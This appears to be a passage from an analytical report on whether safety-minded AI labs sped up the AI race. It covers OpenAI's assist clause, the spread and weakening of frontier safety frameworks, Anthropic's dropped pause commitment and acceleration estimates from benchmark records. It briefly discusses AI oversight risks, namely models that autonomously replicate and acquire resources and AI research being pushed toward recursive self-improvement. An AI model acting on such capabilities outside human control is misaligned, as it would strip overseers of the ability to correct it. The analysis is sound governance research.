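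The status of the assist clause is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out the principles that guide OpenAI's work but omits the clause. Altman came closest to it when he wrote that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. In *Our principles*, Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain the omission.

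The courts have not settled whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. The restructuring loosened the nonprofit's control, although DeepMind had also been the justification for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit.

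### Each founding as a reply to the last

Within two years of OpenAI's launch, its founders distrusted one another with control of AGI, as they had distrusted Google. When they negotiated over a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted initial control. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create, and that Musk's terms would let him create one. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. Musk and Sutskever later founded competing companies.

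| Company | Founded | Whom the founders distrusted | What they would do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | No particular rival | Pursue AGI with the risks in mind |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind | Put a nonprofit in control and share the benefits |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI's leadership | Build carefully and raise rivals' standards |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | Build an AI that seeks the truth |
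| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Developers with products to sell | Sell nothing before superintelligence |

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said in a television interview that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. This is a hypothesis about how such a system would behave and includes no commitment that outsiders could check. xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law but had given up that status by May 2024.

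Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy the next month. They argued that a single product would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Unlike the assist clause, this plan included no condition under which the company would give way to another developer.

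According to Euronews, Altman wrote in 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". The founders in this sequence mostly agreed that it would be dangerous for one person or company to control AGI, and each time they responded by starting another company that might build it.

### More racers or more care?

The clearest evidence that these companies intensified the race is Google's response to OpenAI. Alba and Love describe the 2023 merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, had earlier urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that no other company would have put so much money into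 scaling up language models at that time. Dean's proposal suggests that Google would eventually have made a similar investment, so OpenAI probably only brought that investment forward, by an unknown amount of time.

The best evidence for the other reading is the two companies' research. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way of training AI on human preferences. People compare pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which clip they will prefer, and the AI learns to behave in ways the second model predicts people will like. Developers across the industry now use versions of this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The method also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to set off the AI boom, so the paper is evidence both that the companies took safety seriously and that they sped up AI development.

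In 2018, Brockman claimed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". If he was right, this is another sign of developers competing for a reputation for responsibility, as the race to the top predicts. But this is a rival's complaint, and founding an industry body is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Safety frameworks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after Anthropic did, are a better test of the prediction.

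Both readings are weaker once we consider where the companies' staff would otherwise have worked. Many of OpenAI's early recruits had other offers. A list of salary figures in *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that one had an offer from DeepMind and another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. These people would have advanced AI anyway, so OpenAI can't be blamed for all the progress they made there or, by the same reasoning, credited with all their safety research. Researchers who changed employers also brought ideas for advancing AI along with their concern for safety. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models.

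A new safety-focused company can also make an existing developer less careful by drawing away its safety-minded staff. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left to found Anthropic. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In the earlier risk calculation, losing such staff to the new company cancelled most of the benefit of its entry.

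On balance, the record up to 2023 better supports the first reading. Google made a specific, costly decision to speed up in response to OpenAI, and there is no comparable case from those years of a developer accepting a costly delay because a new rival was more careful. Such a case would be harder to see, though, because companies announce mergers but seldom announce the models they hold back.

### How far the pattern carries over

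The five companies are not independent tests. Musk invested in DeepMind before he co-founded OpenAI and started xAI, and Sutskever worked at Google, then OpenAI, then his own company. All five companies needed enormous amounts of computing power in the same few years, and a small number of technology companies supplied much of the money. The pattern might not hold if a founder found a cheaper route to AGI or a government limited the race. There is also no record of what happened when worried researchers decided not to start a company, and evaluating the participation claim requires that comparison.

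The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI give good reason to discount a founder's promise that good intentions, or a board the company appoints itself, will still restrain the company once competing costs billions. They do not show that the world would have been safer without these companies, since Google might have built the same systems with fewer people worrying about the risks.

Whether outsiders can enforce a safeguard may matter for the next company. No one outside could stop Google from declining to give DeepMind independence, or OpenAI from replacing its profit cap and leaving the assist clause out of its new principles. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI, however, partly survived. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

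## How safety frameworks spread and then weakened

Supporters of the race to the top cite the spread of safety frameworks more than any other example. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve developers had one.

The idea came largely from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, developed it in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea. In an example from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer whose model could help people make biological weapons would need safeguards to stop users from getting that help and security to stop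 anyone from stealing the model. The developer would not deploy the model, even internally, without the safeguards, and would not develop further models with such abilities without the security.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its explanation of the idea |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request |
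| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; days later, companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish theirs |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework, 17 months after Anthropic, as the Paris summit approaches |
| December 2025 | Twelve developers have frameworks |

### Why the other developers followed

This order of events fits a race to the top, but it also fits at least three confounders. They differ in what they predict.

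| Explanation | When companies adopt | Wording | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example | Within months of Anthropic, closest rivals first | Close to Anthropic's policy | Companies competing with Anthropic for staff and customers |
| METR's work | Soon after METR approaches them | METR's terms and components | Companies METR approached |
| Government requests | Just before summits and deadlines | The government's headings | Companies that a government asked, or that signed a pledge |
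| Expected regulation | While strict laws look likely | Close to draft laws | Companies the laws would cover |

Both Anthropic and the UK government have claimed credit for the spread of safety frameworks. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it wrote that the policy had encouraged others to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. A UK minister told Parliament in November 2023 that the government had "secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies", ensuring "a race to the top" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

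OpenAI's timing fits both accounts, because within a few months it had an earlier promise, a government request and a rival's example to respond to. The UK asked companies for their policies in September 2023, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first among the nine areas it asked about. OpenAI's reply of 26 October described a Preparedness Framework already in development. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) summarises that reply as a report on voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July, before Anthropic published its policy.

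OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks its new team would study. This is METR's term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, but Anthropic's first policy also used it, so OpenAI could have taken it from either. OpenAI shared the underlying idea with Anthropic and METR but didn't copy either one's text, and the rest of its design differed from Anthropic's. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would rate each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical.

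The timing suggests that the companies that adopted frameworks later were responding to governments. The Seoul pledge called for frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, dates xAI's first draft to 10 February, the day the summit opened. There is no particular reason why competition for researchers would have peaked in that fortnight. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) also presents the company's framework to governments as progress on promises made at summits. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's original motive, though, because a company reporting to governments would naturally stress what it had done for them.

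The list of adopters supports the same reading, with exceptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul pledge nor published a framework. Naver, a South Korean internet company that seems unlikely to compete with Anthropic for many recruits, had done both. But the pledge carried no penalty, and six signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had still not published a framework.

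It is harder to test whether companies adopted frameworks because they expected regulation. Karnofsky recalls that frameworks appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, and METR designed them partly as practice for future rules. Companies may have wanted to shape those rules or show that they were unnecessary. The laws that now require frameworks came after the first frameworks, so they could have influenced those only if companies anticipated them.

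These explanations overlap, because Anthropic may have influenced the governments. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* noted that several companies were already practising responsible capability scaling, and ministers can more easily ask for something a company has shown to be feasible. Anthropic would then deserve some credit even for Meta's framework, but through its influence on governments rather than through competition. However, METR was already consulting several parties and expected more than one developer to adopt a policy within months. If Anthropic had not existed, METR would probably have taken the idea to other developers, some of which would have employed the people who wrote Anthropic's policy.

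Anthropic's example probably helped to bring forward OpenAI's framework, and perhaps Google DeepMind's. The evidence that it prompted the other companies to write theirs is much weaker. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but those companies may have decided to write one for other reasons. If the people who wrote the rivals' frameworks explained why their managers asked for them, that would be much better evidence.

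### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can adopt a framework without promising much. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises.

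Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. No other company scored above 18%, which was also the median, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. These scores predate the third version of Anthropic's policy.

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low totals. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If developers had been racing to the top on the content of their frameworks, they would have copied each other's better provisions, but mostly they had not. Anthropic's first policy created a senior post responsible for carrying it out. Two years later, Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated risk officer, while the median was 0%. Such a post costs a large company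 very little, but few job applicants or customers would notice it, so the pressure Amodei describes may never have applied to it.

Stelling and colleagues could assess only what companies had written. A company might set its danger thresholds too high and still score well for having them, or have good internal practices that it doesn't publish. It might also break its promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Rankings based on more than frameworks also give different results. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which they ranked third.

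### What happened to the promises

Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two versions of their frameworks. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments. A commitment was any statement binding the company to a practice, whether it said "must" or only "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company had to disclose or what followed from a test result.

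Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings; without them, the share is 70%. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a threshold partly by whether AI was speeding up AI research "(e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", with no number, although the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions.

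The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in a single revision. With the new commitments included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Developers were adding commitments while weakening many of their existing ones, and a count can't establish whether the additions made up for the losses.

Zhu also measured how many changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was announced if the account revealed that this commitment, or a class of commitments including it, had moved in this direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its class but not the direction or substance, and silent if it did neither. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, and the lenient rate does not:

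strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision, for instance, contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The omission rate was 57% (24 of 42) by a strict standard, which counts partly announced changes as omissions, and 24% by a lenient standard, which does not. Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate 30%. By the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer intent to hide changes, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe additions.

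The 64% figure depends on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu grouped changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49%. The 64% also leaves out Anthropic's best disclosures. For most of its later revisions, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit, which no other developer does, and Zhu treated those revisions as fully disclosed. But Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, version 3.0, and its written account did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes by the strict standard.

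A Claude model did the first round of coding, using a codebook that Zhu wrote. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest, had the model repeat the work three times, and re-examined every entry where a repeat gave a different result. Two other Claude models independently coded a sample of fifty. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but much less closely on how fully the developer had announced a change. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

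Nearly all of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is more reliable than either. But Zhu was the only human who coded the documents, and one of the companies under study made all the AI coders, though the results don't make that company look good.

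### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. If a model reached the next threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its training or release. Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security measures had to stop. It said that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the relevant risks. On its policy updates page (2026), Anthropic also disclosed lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late.

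Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever others did and those it recommended for the whole industry. The first group includes the third-level protections already in place. The second includes security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own future obligation.

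Anthropic gave several reasons for relaxing its safety commitment. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a judgment by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Above all, it relied on the participation claim itself, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace.

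Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company is going ahead. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

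Anthropic also made promises that depend on its competitors, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains them. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
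- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safety.
- If any competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The last promise explicitly encourages a race to the top, since a rival could raise Anthropic's standards. But neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is where the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions hold, as OpenAI does with its assist clause.

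### The defence and the reply

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue if others' work posed unacceptable risks, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

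Karnofsky thinks a framework works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without its policy, because that took sustained work from many teams with other priorities. But Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the thresholds for the next level within two years, and he saw no way to build the required security in that time without something like a pause lasting years. Staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that a model was below the threshold. Karnofsky also expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

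Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how the race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies, which would make them behave better. He now thinks committed employees at some companies use a policy to get good things done, and other companies then match whatever is visible. If that is right, counting published frameworks is a poor test of the race to the top, and outsiders would learn more by checking whether particular safeguards spread.

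Critics replied that a commitment is not real if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. Williams and Freund report that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific examples of such promises, and that revising the policy took about a year of hard work. He does wish the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

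Another criticism directly challenges the participation claim. A company is careful only if it acts carefully under pressure. If Anthropic keeps up with a careless rival by accepting similar risks, it stops being the careful developer whose presence was supposed to help. In the earlier sum of risks, the entrant helped only because its risk was well below the average. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic would still have better safeguards than the rival at the same speed. That is possible, but it is a smaller advantage than Anthropic promised in its original policy.

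Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but later came to accept it, because they thought admitting a constraint was better than keeping a promise that wouldn't be followed. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the company's honesty in 2026, but it also makes the original commitment weaker evidence. A promise to pause is a credible signal only if the company expects to bear the losses from pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to bear them.

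Anthropic's later revisions have strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. In July Anthropic stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

### Did other developers weaken theirs in response?

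Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. Several had already weakened theirs before version 3.0 came out, so it can't have been the cause. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened 30 existing commitments and strengthened two.

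Zhu's counts allow a rough comparison between those revisions and the ones that other developers made in 2026. They exclude new commitments.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 71% |
| xAI, three revisions in 2025 | 19 | 13 | 59% |
| **All 2025 revisions** | **66** | **22** | **75%** |
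| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Naver, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| **All 2026 revisions** | **61** | **41** | **60%** |

The share of weakenings fell from 75% to 60%, whereas it should have risen if Anthropic's retreat had set off a general one. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the two groups contain different companies, and of the 2026 revisions only xAI's has a date that places it clearly after Anthropic's. xAI did weaken a larger share of its commitments than before, but it had already been weakening them for a year. A dropped promise to pause also counts the same as a narrower reporting duty, although the prediction was mainly about pauses. Doubts about whether Anthropic's example caused rivals to adopt frameworks apply equally to whether it caused their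 later revisions, since political pressure for safety had eased for every company.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices more broadly, gave Anthropic a C+ in July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. Frameworks are only one part of what the index covers, so the grades don't isolate the effect of version 3.0, but they put Anthropic slightly ahead of its closest rivals five months after it dropped the pause commitment. The small gap could mean that the rivals have caught up with Anthropic's standards, or that Anthropic was never far enough ahead to raise their standards much.

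## Whether a safety-focused developer sped up the race

For Anthropic's participation to have made the outcome safer, any improvement it made to its rivals' standards has to outweigh the acceleration it caused. Its position on acceleration has shifted since 2022, when it held a model back. It later aimed to stay near the frontier, and by late 2026 its models were setting records.

### From holding back to leading

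Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In its March 2023 strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

These events are well documented, but their effect is harder to judge. Claude existed for at most about eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and releasing it then might have started the chatbot boom early. Holding it back counts in Anthropic's favour only compared with a world where Anthropic built Claude and released it at once, not with one where Anthropic, and therefore Claude, never existed.

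*Core Views* also described a trade-off. Anthropic said it must make every effort to stop safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This argument supports having frontier models to study, but it includes no promise not to build the best one. In his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive because it left out incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain from accelerating, and Anthropic didn't explain why they would resist, or how its actions would affect other developers.

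Some early supporters thought they had heard a firmer promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022, recalled a narrower version, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, letting somebody else put out better ones first. Some employees later said that this was never a commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time. Another said that, before joining, they had never had the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art. All these accounts rest on memories of private conversations. Several well-informed people clearly believed there was a promise, but it is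 unclear whether Amodei made one.

Claude 2 fitted Gwern's version, since it was much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and described as advancing the frontier, did not. Critics feared that OpenAI would respond by releasing its next model sooner with less testing, or by moving chips and researchers from safety to capabilities. Defenders answered that Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out. Google had also published results for a strong new model shortly before, so Anthropic could have accelerated the field only through what Claude 3 added beyond that. One defender guessed that this had brought later models forward by three months at most. The critics' best reply was that rivals respond even to the appearance of a small lead.

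Later data do not settle the argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best models began improving much faster in April 2024. That was a month after Claude 3's release, too soon for a rival to have trained a stronger model in response. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first of those.

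### Taking a developer's models out of the record

Outsiders can make a first estimate of acceleration from the dates on which models came out. They need a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. The method has three steps:

1. List the best score that any model had reached at each date.
2. Delete one developer's models and make the list again.
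3. For each level of capability, count the days between the first list reaching it and the second list reaching it.

OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.7 in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 104 days later, was the first model from another developer to beat it on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models. Removing OpenAI's models from the list therefore delays that level of capability by 104 days. Removing Anthropic's models changes nothing between September 2024 and April 2025, because OpenAI and Google built all four record-setting models in that period.

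By November 2026 Anthropic was in front. Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November, scored 174, and the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one way to express the lead is:

(174 − 169) / 14 = 0.36 years, or about four months

On 17 November, however, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) calls them the two models that top the index. Counting the days, as in step 3, gives an acceleration of about a week.

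The four-month figure assumes that, without Fable 5.2, the rest of the field would have climbed from 169 at its average pace. But the best score rises in jumps, when companies release models, and OpenAI was about to release one. Anthropic's lead was equal to four months of average progress, but it lasted a week. If OpenAI would have released the same model on the same day anyway, a week is the better estimate of how much sooner the world got a model scoring 174.

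Both figures are imprecise. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so the uncertainty in one score can be as wide as Fable 5.2's lead. Epoch's scores also change. Lee earlier reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, rather than 169, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That three-point difference is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress.

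Which developer leads also depends on the subject tested. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead overall, but three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks, though they called it bad at software engineering. If the main danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, a lead in software engineering may matter more than rank on a general index.

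Changes in the lead since GPT-4's release in March 2023 give a rough limit on such estimates. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one developer to another. That makes 13 spells at the top in about 44 months, an average of 3.4 months each. A spell ends when a rival overtakes the leader, so deleting the leader's models cannot delay any level it reached by more than the length of that spell. Spells varied in length, but the average suggests that deleting any single developer's models usually makes a difference of a few months or less.

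### What the estimate leaves out

This method assumes that every other company would have behaved the same way without Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months early because it expected Fable 5.2. Without Anthropic, the world would have waited a little over two months for a model scoring 174, instead of a week. The four-month figure has a similar flaw, because it relies on a pace of 14 points a year, measured while Anthropic was already competing. If the pace without Anthropic would have been 10 points a year, the same five-point lead would represent six months.

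The method also leaves out money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes $500 billion of deals for computing power. Amodei replied that these deals were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the field down. Without Anthropic, some of this computing power would have gone to OpenAI or Google, and companies might never have built the rest. An early Anthropic investor says critics are wrong to think AI would have arrived much more slowly without his money, but he accepts that the criticism has some force because like-minded investors tend to make the same choices.

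The founders' departure from OpenAI could lower the estimate of how much Anthropic sped up the race. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI describes Amodei insisting on training GPT-3 with all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while colleagues argued for growing more gradually. If this group had stayed, OpenAI might have advanced faster than it did. Some critics argue from the same history that the founders did more to start the race before 2021 than Anthropic has done since. They may be right, but that acceleration would have happened even if Anthropic had never existed.

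Release dates can also mislead. Claude existed for months in 2022 before the public could use it, and a developer may be using a much stronger model internally than any it sells. Outsiders who compare public models could miss a lead that is already speeding up the developer's own research.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, and then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. He says the company eventually came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI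 systems. Zarkesh arrived too late to witness the early years, but his account of the middle period resembles what Moskovitz and Gwern say they understood.

He thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race significantly in three ways. It has itself pushed the frontier. It has helped Chinese companies through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. And it has pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

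Deleting models from the record tests only the first of these effects. If Claude had not existed, Chinese companies could have distilled OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so Anthropic added only what they could not have learned elsewhere. The pressure on rivals could be the largest effect, but it is the hardest to check because OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to automate AI research.

Zarkesh is more worried about how leading affects Anthropic's judgment. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens if it thinks better of its rivals, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially Altman and OpenAI. He says the same incentive affects employees, who think of themselves as altruists and find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He did not realize how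 much it had affected his own reasoning until he left. In the race models, a developer's attitude to its rivals is fixed, but if Zarkesh is right, competing makes that attitude more hostile.

Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Developers normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh calls the decision "a true olive branch" and a step towards an agreed limit on the speed of progress. He fears that Anthropic will find reasonable arguments against any such limit and be unable to tell them apart from its commercial interests. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

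Anthropic's incentive to distrust its rivals does not make the distrust mistaken, and OpenAI's treatment of its own safeguards gives Anthropic some grounds for it. Even the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic's models are "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Some of Anthropic's staff also seem able to consider the possibility that Zarkesh says they avoid. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key employees who stayed had publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

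But the technology analyst Ben Thompson shares Zarkesh's diagnosis. He had argued in June, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

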